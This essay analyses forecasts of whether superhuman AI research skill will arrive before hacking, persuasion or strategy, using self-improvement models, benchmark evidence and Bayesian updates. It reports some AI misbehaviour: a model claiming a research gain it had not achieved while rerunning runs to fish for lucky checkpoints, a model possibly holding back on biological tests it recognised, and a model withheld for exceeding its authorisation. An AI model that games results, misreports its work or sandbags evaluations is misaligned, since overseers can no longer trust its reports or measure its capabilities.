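These forecasts agree that AI research comes first, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasters had worked separately, because they share authors, advisers and data. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Model and its three updates in 2026 all come from one small group, so they amount to one view as it changed over time.

Other forecasters are close to that group. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that Anthropic's prediction is unlikely to come true, and thanks Kokotajlo, Lifland and METR's Ajeya Cotra for comments or discussion. Kokotajlo used Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of uplift in his August forecast, and chose a longer doubling time partly out of deference to Greenblatt and Lifland. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)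 calls the community "a small world". Sharing views probably makes each forecast better, but it also makes the forecasters' agreement weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

The forecasts overlap even more in their data. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts of a fast takeoff often rely on the same METR time horizons. Since November, they have also relied on data from one company, Anthropic. The AI Futures Project used several methods to date the SAR, and most of the dates fell between February 2027 and mid-2028. One method extrapolates Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated, and another keeps only the simulations that match METR's estimate for Anthropic. Others extrapolate people's own reports of how much AI helps them. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps, several of these dates will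 be too early for the same reason.

The three methods from August are also less independent than they look. Kokotajlo was struck that they gave nearly the same date for the AC. He had guessed the settings without working out the results in his head, which makes it less likely that he picked them to agree. But he chose the settings for all three methods, and the same model turned them into dates. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

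A standard formula shows how much this could matter. If *n* equally good forecasts have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Six forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 6 / 5, or 1.2 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation here, but 0.8 doesn't seem far-fetched for forecasts with the same authors and much of the same data.

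Data from other companies would help most. Naam argues from records of how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google that progress is much slower than the forecasts predict. He finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because it hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Those who expect faster progress rely heavily on data from Anthropic, so they and Naam, the best-known sceptic, could both be right about the companies they studied.

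In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and it has since moved them earlier three times, which suggests that the group responds to evidence. But that evidence was all about the speed of AI progress. None of the updates tested whether AI research comes before hacking, persuasion or strategy, because the model would have given the same dates either way. The agreement among the forecasts is therefore weak evidence about when AI research could become superhuman, and almost none about whether it will be first. Aschenbrenner's argument about work done at a computer is more useful for judging the order, because people can check it one skill at a time.

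The table compares the order each forecast assumes. "Lead" means the time from superhuman AI research to AI that is superhuman, or at least expert, at nearly everything.

| Forecast | What comes first | Argued for or built in | Lead of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) | A general remote worker who can do AI research | Argued for: the job needs only a computer | About a year or less |
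| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025) | Research of all kinds | Argued for, from growth in AI research effort | None needed |
| *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) | No single skill; change takes decades | Argued for, from how past technologies spread | None |
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | Coding, with strong hacking early on, then AI research | Partly both: a supplement gives reasons for each gap | Four or five months |
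| GATE (2025) | Whatever needs the least computing power | Built in | None |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Coding, then AI research | Mostly built in, by definition | Lifland: at least a 60% chance of under three years |
| METR's simpler model (February 2026) | No order within AI research | Built in | Not modelled |
| Policy paper by more than 20 authors (September 2026) | AI research, as the possible cause of an explosion | Argued for | No figure given here |
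| AI Futures Project update (November 2026) | Coding, then AI research | Mostly built in, by definition | At least a 35–65% chance of under 14 months, depending on the author |

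## How long could AI research skill stay ahead of other capabilities?

Scenario writers expect superhuman AI research to arrive between a few months and several years before AI that is superhuman at nearly everything. If the lead lasts six weeks, the order will hardly matter, because a developer will barely have finished testing its superhuman researcher before it has a superhuman strategist too. A five-year lead will give rivals time to catch up and governments time to write rules, while the developer still depends on people for strategy and laboratory work. The length of the lead depends on whether and how quickly superhuman AI researchers can develop AI with the other skills.

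### Can AI researchers teach skills they lack?

Bostrom thought a system good enough at improving AI could acquire every other capability. *AI 2027* depends on much the same idea, and its critics have objected that building a better model takes more than skill at machine learning. To make a model better at law, someone has to obtain legal work to train on, recognise a good argument, and find out from lawyers where the model fails. To make it better at fiction, someone has to tell good prose from bad. A system could be superhuman at designing training runs and still be a poor judge of legal arguments or prose.

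Defenders of the scenario reply that human researchers already make models better at things the researchers can't do well themselves. An engineer who has never written a short story can train a model that writes good ones, because pretraining works much the same way for any subject with enough text. Defenders also think a system able to beat the best AI researchers would have to learn quickly, so it could study law when it needed to.

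The experiment by Gunjal and colleagues on medical questions roughly tests the two positions. About two-thirds of the gain over simple ratings remained when a model wrote the rubrics without reference answers, so most of the improvement needed no outside medical knowledge. But the model had presumably already learned a lot of the enormous amount people have written about medicine.

The objection is much stronger for skills that leave few records. For example, nobody publishes records of which messages worked in attempts to manipulate a government ministry. Slow experiments cause a similar problem, which is why MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect research to speed up less in drug development and high-energy physics than in mathematics and computer science.

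Better learning methods could make up for some of the missing data. If AI researchers found a method that learned ten times as much from each result, an agent running 100 four-week biology experiments at a time could learn in about nine months what would otherwise take nearly eight years. People learn most skills from far fewer examples than language models do, so such methods are probably possible. The main uncertainty about transfer is whether automated researchers would find them soon, and we can infer little about that from their skill at writing fast kernels.

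### How fast could the feedback go?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a simple model of how fast AI software could improve. The model starts when AI can do all the research and holds the number of chips fixed, so progress comes only from better software. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

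The outcome depends on a number *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the work that researchers have ever put in. If *S* is efficiency and *E* is cumulative effort, then

*S* ∝ *E*^*r*, and so *E* ∝ *S*^(1/*r*).

The speed follows in three steps:

1. Each time *S* doubles, *E* must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
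2. The extra work needed for a doubling is proportional to the work already done, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before.
3. The AI workforce is now twice as large, so the time required changes by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1).

With *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.167), or about 0.89, times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. The factor is 2^0.25, or about 1.19, with *r* = 0.8, so progress slows. At *r* = 1 the pace stays constant.

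The table shows how long a given number of doublings would take if the first took one month. Forethought suggests that each doubling might take roughly a month or two soon after full automation.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | 5 doublings (32-fold) | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 times as long | 31 months | 85 years | Never, in practice |
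| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 7 months | 25 months | 14 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 times as long | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |

If another skill is only five doublings behind AI research, the lead is well under a year whether *r* is 0.8 or 1.2. If the skill is 20 doublings behind, the lead is eight months when *r* is 1.2 and 14 years when *r* is 0.8. Nobody knows how many doublings separate AI research from, say, strategy, so knowing whether *r* is above 1 isn't enough to estimate the lead.

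### What do we know about *r*?

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For algorithms in general, Forethought found a median improvement of 28% a year on problems with large datasets, while the number of people in relevant jobs grew by about 7% a year. That gives an *r* of about 4, though Forethought warns that the estimate depends on questionable assumptions.

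Estimates for particular kinds of AI are lower. The first three rows below come from studies collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). The last two are Forethought's judgements.

| Software | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
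| AI software overall, with growing hardware | – | 1–4 |
| AI software overall, on fixed hardware | – | 0.5–2 |

Only the range for language models is entirely above 1. They are the most relevant case, since automated researchers will probably be built on them. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed it down.

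However, *r* can't stay above 1 forever, because there must be some limit to what a fixed number of chips can do. Forethought doubts that the limit is close to human ability. It notes that training the first fully automated researchers will probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses before adulthood, which suggests there will be a lot of room for improvement.

Even with an *r* below 1, progress wouldn't become slow immediately. In Forethought's example with *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. That could be enough for AI to gain a skill it was already close to having.

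### Do experiments set the limit?

All these estimates come from years when researchers had more and more computing power for experiments. Some of the progress credited to research effort may have come from the extra computing power, so Forethought lowered its range for the returns to effort from 1–4 to 0.5–2 for fixed hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method is to see what companies do when wages rise relative to the price of computing. If *K* is research computing power, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of computing, their basic equation is

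ln(*K*/*H*) = σ ln(*w*/*p*) + a constant,

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, a flood of AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, as it did with Erdil and Barnett's figure of 0.7.

Whitfill and Wu got two contradictory estimates of σ. Their basic model gave 2.58, which would make labour and computing power good substitutes. A second model gave −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

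The two models conflict because they count different things. AI companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. The basic model counts raw computation, which became much cheaper relative to wages, so companies appear to have switched to the cheaper input. The second model counts experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, which suggests they couldn't do without them.

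The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power. This assumption especially undermines the second model, because it fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments that each company could run. It may also be far off, since an Epoch AI estimate suggests that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. The first estimate is also uncertain, since it fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently.

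How long the lead lasts depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. It also suggests that automated researchers could design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. But predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than finding out which new method will work at that scale.

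Some improvements may also be useless without more chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training computing power. With *T* = 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* again to 1,000 adds nothing. There is some evidence that real progress is a bit like this. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation, though. Developers may have found methods that suit larger and larger scales because they kept getting more chips, and they might find different ones if the chips ran out.

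The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, so a hard limit on experiments would slow progress without stopping it. If progress depended entirely on that growth, ten doublings would take almost six years.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or chips. Their model multiplies three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

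- The return to research effort is about 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms both roughly tripled each year.
- A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- The remaining number is how much research effort rises with each extra point. It has to exceed 1 / (1 × 6.5), or about 15%.

They estimated the last number at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not clearly help engineers when it came out. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09. This figure is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate their gains and labour is only one input to research. It also combines a survey about one model with the score of another.

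So the feedback was probably too weak to sustain itself. This is compatible with METR's later estimates, which imply that AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace by a factor of about 1.7. AI can make progress much faster while the numbers of people and chips are growing, but progress could still fade if that growth stopped.

Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is rising. Taken at face value, the doubling of reported productivity in Anthropic's informal polls would pass the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about five points higher than the older one. The polls are too weak as evidence to establish that this has happened, but they show how quickly the answer could change.

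Even feedback above the threshold might produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process free would halve the total cost, and then the gains would stop. Some methods also have a ceiling. A kernel that already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed can get at most twice as fast. AI research skill could pull ahead of the other skills for a few months during such a burst.

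### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Suppose automated researchers make a model a thousand times cheaper to run without changing what it can do, so its developer can run a thousand copies for the price of one. If the model couldn't win over a suspicious official, its copies probably can't either, because they share its weaknesses and no program can pick out their best attempt.

Forethought notes that when training gets cheaper, a developer can spend the savings on a larger model, and larger models tend to gain new abilities. It also thinks new abilities have done much more than pure efficiency to make AI useful. Using a single *r* has the weakness of treating a new ability as equivalent to some number of extra copies.

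Tadepalli objects to this equivalence. If researchers were interchangeable, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency (how much work AI does per unit of computing power) from capability (the share of AI research tasks it can do). In this model, progress accelerates by itself only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks.

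Each part has its own version of *r*, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides its growth rate of 0.92 by research staff's growth rate of 0.86 (both in logarithmic units per year) and gets 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he gets 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Both values exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations, but he says this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

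"Capability" in these results covers only AI research, and Tadepalli measures its growth with METR's time horizons for software and research tasks. The results therefore aren't evidence that other skills would improve too, since AI could learn to do every research task in the model without getting any better at persuasion. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, which may be the most important limit on AI research. Superhuman research taste may be the most important way around that limit, but the model counts it only as a gain in efficiency.

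Cunningham and colleagues address the other skills more directly. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research:

better algorithms → narrow capability → better algorithms.

This loop could accelerate while broad capability improved slowly, which would widen the lead. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to be narrow in the near term, with rapid gains in coding, mathematics and other work that is easy to check. But a narrow system working to raise its benchmark scores might discover a method that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. Other skills could then catch up quickly and with little warning, even after a long lead.

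### How long a lead does each view imply?

The lead times below are rough judgements. They apply to skills in which AI is still well short of the best human specialists when it becomes superhuman at AI research.

| View | Lead over other work at a computer | Lead over laboratory science |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers find general learning methods, *r* is above 1 and small experiments are enough | A few months | A year or more |
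| General methods work, but *r* is below 1 or progress needs more chips | One to several years | Several years |
| Each skill needs its own data and feedback | Months for law, perhaps years for strategy | Many years |
| AI becomes cheaper and better at narrow work, but not much broader | Indefinite, until someone finds a better learning method | Indefinite |

A lead of only a few weeks looks unlikely under any of these views. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, so a skill that needs a new model can't arrive much faster at first. Forethought thinks developers could use efficiency gains to make each training run shorter than the last. Developers could also add skills to an existing model with a little extra training, but that works best for skills the model nearly has already.

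The first two views differ enormously if the other skills are far behind. If a shortage of chips limited the speedup to a factor of five, the 114 years of human research that *AI 2027* fits into four or five months would take about 23 years. The lead should be shorter than 23 years, because superintelligence is much harder to reach than the ability to beat the best specialists, but the short lead depends heavily on assuming that experiments won't slow research down.

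A lead of one to three years over strategy and the harder kinds of persuasion seems a reasonable central guess, although the evidence is also consistent with six months or ten years. General learning methods have worked across many subjects, which counts against a very long lead. But the feedback was probably below the self-sustaining level in September 2026, and nobody has shown that AI can learn these skills without a lot of slow practice on real people. There may be no lead at all over hacking, short text conversations and perhaps forecasting, because AI already matches or beats the best people at much of that work.

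## What observations would count for or against this order?

New results will make it easier to judge which capability becomes superhuman first, but only if they would look different under different orders. Three hypotheses cover most of the possibilities:

- Research first: AI surpasses the best specialists at the whole job of AI research more than six months before it does so at any other power-relevant capability.
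- Broad rise: AI research and its closest rival reach that bar within six months of each other, and most other skills follow soon after.
- Another capability first: AI surpasses the best specialists at the whole job of hacking, persuasion or some other rival more than six months before it does so at AI research.

The six-month margin is arbitrary. The list also leaves out mixed cases, such as AI research and hacking skills becoming superhuman at about the same time while all the others take years longer.

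An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it was more likely under that hypothesis. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely, and is the observation's probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way.

### Why coding benchmarks barely help

A record on a coding benchmark would be very weak evidence that research skill comes first. The chance of a new model setting one is perhaps 95% if research comes first or if all skills rise together. It is still perhaps 90% if another capability comes first, because hacking draws on coding and companies sell coding agents in any case. The likelihood ratio between research first and another capability first is 95/90, or about 1.06. Someone who thought those two equally likely would raise their probability of research first from 50% to just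 over 51%.

Coding benchmarks can also miss differences in research skill. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Sol came within half a percentage point of Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). But when OpenAI asked both models to speed up the training of a small language model, Astra cut the time by 42.87% on average and Sol by 14.59%, according to a personal blog post, therandomarchivist's *2027*.

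### What researchers want companies to measure

Anthropic argued in its June 2026 report that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this requires evidence from inside the companies. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the purpose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Some are experiments, such as comparing teams of people, teams of AI agents and mixed teams on the same research tasks. If the agents do best alone, people are no longer adding much. Others need only company records:

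- how researchers divide their time between activities
- the share of research spending that goes on computing power rather than salaries
- the share of computing power that goes on running AI agents inside the company
- which actions AI agents may take without a person's approval

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers some of the same topics. It reports how much research AI leads, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company allocates its computing power.

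AISI's *Technical primer* (30 November 2026) discusses what evidence would help governments and the public track automated research. AISI also plans to draft voluntary industry standards to make automated research more transparent, according to Inc. Russia (2026).

These proposals would show how far companies have automated AI research, but not whether AI research skill comes first, because none of them compares it with another skill. Companies could make that comparison with little extra work by applying the same measures to their sales, legal and security teams. It would be evidence of a broad rise in capabilities if agents gained permission to act alone in those teams at about the same rate as in research, and evidence that research skill comes first if they gained it only in research.

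### Research without human direction

If AI ran whole research projects alone while people still had to direct its other long tasks, that would be strong evidence that AI research skill is developing first. The closest published figure is from Anthropic, where Claude led 26% of research under supervision in August. Inc. Russia reports that the company had recorded no fully autonomous process for developing new models. AISI writes that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

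Hacking looks further along on this measure. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with serious defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Given only an objective, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

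The network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. AISI had also turned off one Windows defence, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result doesn't show that AI can reliably break into well-defended organisations, but a model did work on a hard problem for most of a day without direction, using habits that research also needs.

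### Open-ended research

A good test of open-ended research would mix AI papers with human papers and hide from the graders which were which. Kirgis and colleagues did not do this. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) reduced the need for such judgements by using a numerical target. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new way of improving an already trained model. The target was the gain from a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method or had internet access.

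GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gains on a generous reading. Part of that came from rerunning nearly identical training runs until one looked good by luck, and its method also made training slower. Owen and Bye estimate the figure at 15% after adjusting for both. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, although it reported one. It described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

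Newer models had probably seen the paper in training but still couldn't match its result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method from memory. So implementing a known idea was also difficult, at least on this task. The test covers only one invention, and a published success is a demanding target, since most researchers' ideas don't work that well either.

Results on narrower tests of research taste are more encouraging. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and others in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. According to therandomarchivist, the doubling time on a newer test called TasteVal was about three months when measured by experimental computing power, but 14.6 months when measured by the quality reached on a fixed budget. The difference is so large that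 someone could use the same benchmark to argue that taste will soon catch up or that it will lag for years.

### Growth in capability beyond growth in computing power

If AI is speeding up research, models should improve faster than growth in computing power can explain. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring how much less computation it takes each year to reach a fixed score. For example, if a company trains a model with four times the computing power it used last year, and last year's methods would have needed 12 times as much to produce an equally good model, better methods account for the remaining factor of three.

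Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's total spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year. Steady growth can't explain an acceleration, because it was already part of the earlier trend. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

Other causes are harder to exclude. Forecasting AI Futures suggests that part of the Mythos jump may have come from a larger class of model, in which case the faster pace could be temporary. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Anthropic's trend may have got steeper because the company was catching up with OpenAI.

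An acceleration caused by AI would favour the view that research skill comes first if it were much larger in AI research than in skills such as negotiation. Acceleration alone wouldn't establish this order, even if AI certainly caused it, because a broad rise in AI capabilities would also be expected to produce it.

### Secrecy and staffing

If a company gets great value from its best model's AI research skill, it might keep that model to itself, which should widen the gap between internal and released models. Inc. Russia reports that AISI's leaders described such a pattern in a letter to the UK prime minister, saying that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them.

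But a company would also hold back a model that was too good at hacking or too hard to control. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation. A wider gap is therefore weak evidence unless we know why the company is waiting.

Hiring is ambiguous for a different reason. Chan and colleagues treat a falling number of researchers as a sign of automation, but a company whose researchers become more productive might want more of them. A fall would be most informative if the company kept hiring in other departments. There doesn't seem to be a reliable public series of headcounts for the leading companies.

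Spending is easier to follow. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's use of agents in research in September would have cost, at the prices outsiders are charged, about twice its researchers' pay excluding stock awards. The average researcher oversaw nearly six eight-hour days of agent work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Useful research probably rose much less than this twelvefold increase in activity.

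### Long persuasion trials and real businesses

One especially useful experiment, which nobody seems to have run, would have AI systems and skilled human persuaders each try to win people's trust over several weeks, then ask those people to make a high-stakes decision. If AI clearly won while agents were still bad at open-ended research, that would be evidence that persuasion will become superhuman before AI research skill.

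One test would give AI systems and experienced managers the same amount of money to start businesses. If 20% of the human-run businesses and 40% of the AI-run ones made a profit, the test would need about 80 businesses of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The closest existing evidence is Epoch AI's test of models on its own staff's work, in which no model met the standard for an employee.

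The same model's results in different fields matter more than any one of these measures. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 6.2 percentage points on OpenAI's new test of professional work and by 5.2 points on an outside one. These similar gains may not represent similar progress, because a point on one benchmark may reflect a much larger improvement than a point on another. A fair comparison would measure how often the model beats the best specialists in each field.

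The table gives the reading that each hypothesis predicts. The predictions are judgements.

| Indicator | Research first | Broad rise | Another capability first | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research led without human direction | High, while people still direct AI's other long tasks | Rises along with undirected work elsewhere | Low, while AI hacks or persuades alone | Near zero for whole projects; 26% at Anthropic under supervision |
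| Capability growth net of compute | Speeds up most in AI research | Speeds up about equally everywhere | Need not speed up | About 1.9 times the earlier pace at Anthropic, on well-specified tasks |
| Open-ended research graded blind | Matches experts before AI masters other open-ended work | Matches experts at about the same time | Still poor when a rival skill is superhuman | No blind result; 15% of a human method's gains in Owen and Bye's test |
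| Gap between internal and released models | Widens, to keep a research advantage | Little change | May widen, for safety | Months, for some models |
| Hiring of researchers | Falls before other hiring | Falls along with other hiring | Holds up | No reliable public figure |
| Persuasion trials lasting weeks | Experts still win | AI draws level as research does | AI may win early | No known trial |
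| AI-run businesses | Still need human managers | Succeed as AI research matures | May succeed early | No known controlled trial |
| Spread between domains | Widens, with research ahead | Stays narrow | Widens, with a rival ahead | Hacking ahead on undirected work; persuasion and strategy hard to compare |

### What developers' thresholds show

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, making it the company's first externally released model to reach that level. GPT-6.2 Sol fell short. Under the 2025 wording of OpenAI's framework, a High model helps about as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. The next level, "Critical", requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

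The five tests behind the rating, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, ask a model to:

- find the cause of a failed research experiment
- write a fast kernel for an OpenAI chip
- train a small language model more quickly
- improve an existing model within a fixed budget
- train a model that makes accurate predictions from competition data

These are all useful parts of research engineering, but none requires the model to choose a research question. Mowshowitz doubts that the tests are very informative by themselves, but thinks they are good enough when combined with experience using the model inside the company.

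The rating is therefore good evidence that Astra is a valuable research assistant but weak evidence about the order, because all three hypotheses predict that some model would become this useful. OpenAI's hacking ratings came earlier, with High in February 2026 and Critical in September. That slightly favours another capability coming first, although the same level may not be equally demanding in both categories. The words "externally released" also leave open that an internal model had reached High before.

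Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. People have disagreed for months about how close that is. In spring 2026, Anthropic estimated that a doubling would require an uplift roughly ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research thought that estimate was far too high. It guessed that overall progress would double if staff did all their work about five times as fast, and it read the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eight times as fast.

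By September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from METR's November report and Anthropic's policy that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Anthropic's stock-market filing of 10 November also suggested this.

The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to count the whole acceleration that METR estimated (1.9) or only AI's part of it (about 1.7). Given the uncertainty in both figures, it was reasonable for Anthropic to act as if it had crossed the threshold. But a company can cross it with excellent AI assistants and human leadership, so crossing it doesn't show that AI has surpassed the best researchers, and it provides no evidence about persuasion or strategy.

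### A worked example

GPT-6 Astra's results allow a rough comparison of hacking and research skill within one model. It broke into AISI's hardened network in every completed run, but failed to match a published training method that it had probably memorised. Suppose someone starts by giving the three hypotheses equal probability, and judges that this pair of results had a 20% chance if research skill comes first, 40% if capabilities rise together, and 60% if another capability comes first.

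To update, multiply each starting probability by its likelihood, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 100%.

| Hypothesis | Before | Likelihood | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research first | 33.3% | 20% | 6.7% | 17% |
| Broad rise | 33.3% | 40% | 13.3% | 33% |
| Another capability first | 33.3% | 60% | 20.0% | 50% |

These likelihoods are invented, and the 20% may be too low. The network had no human defenders, while the research task required matching some of the best recent human work. Tests this unequal in difficulty might be fairly common even if research comes first. If we raise the 20% to 40%, the final probabilities become 29%, 29% and 43%, which still favour another capability coming first, but less strongly.

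This result makes it more likely that hacking will become superhuman before AI research skill does, but it is no reason to expect superhuman persuasion sooner. The update shouldn't be repeated in full for every similar result, because ten simulated networks that reward the same skills are much less informative than ten independent tests.

### Benchmarks favour work that a program can check

This evidence can mislead mainly because people build benchmarks mostly from tasks that are easy to grade. Chan and colleagues note that current tests of AI research mainly cover software engineering and leave out much else, such as generating and ranking ideas. METR's time horizon is based on similar tasks. According to Understanding AI, METR hired programmers and timed them on tasks such as speeding up a financial program with custom kernels.

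Measuring only what is easy to check favours the research-first view whether or not it is true. Suppose half of AI research is easy to check, and AI is at 90% of the best human level on that half and 20% on the other. Its overall level in AI research is then 55%. Suppose it is also at 60% in persuasion, where hardly anything is easy to check. A benchmark built from the easily checked half of AI research will give a score of 90%, and persuasion will have no score. Readers will conclude that AI is far ahead in AI research, when it is actually slightly better at persuasion.

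The bias is strongest when AI research is compared with strategy and long-term persuasion. It is much weaker in comparisons with hacking, since a program can usually check whether an attack worked. Evaluators can reduce the bias by using expensive human graders for every skill, including AI research.

Another approach is to measure something that doesn't depend on checkable answers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Researchers can measure it on letters and legal arguments as easily as on code. If OpenAI reported it separately for each kind of text, outsiders could see whether the models were improving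 evenly. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, so it can't show that a skill has become superhuman.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on some biological tests, where outside evaluators got conflicting results. If models hold back mainly on tests of dangerous skills, those skills will look less advanced than they are, which again biases the evidence towards AI research skill coming first. Nobody has established that this is happening.

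Private data could correct some of these errors, but companies decide what to release. Anthropic, for example, redacted METR's report. According to Way Into AI, a slide from Anthropic's share offering shows its pretraining efficiency curving upwards on an axis with no numbers.

Selective publication can make even accurate figures almost worthless as evidence. Suppose a company's internal measure has an 80% chance of rising sharply if AI research skill comes first and a 40% chance if capabilities rise together. If the company chose the measure beforehand, a sharp rise has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of research coming first. But if it tracks ten independent measures and publishes only the most impressive, the chance that at least one rises sharply is almost 100% in the first case and 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%, in the second. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.006.

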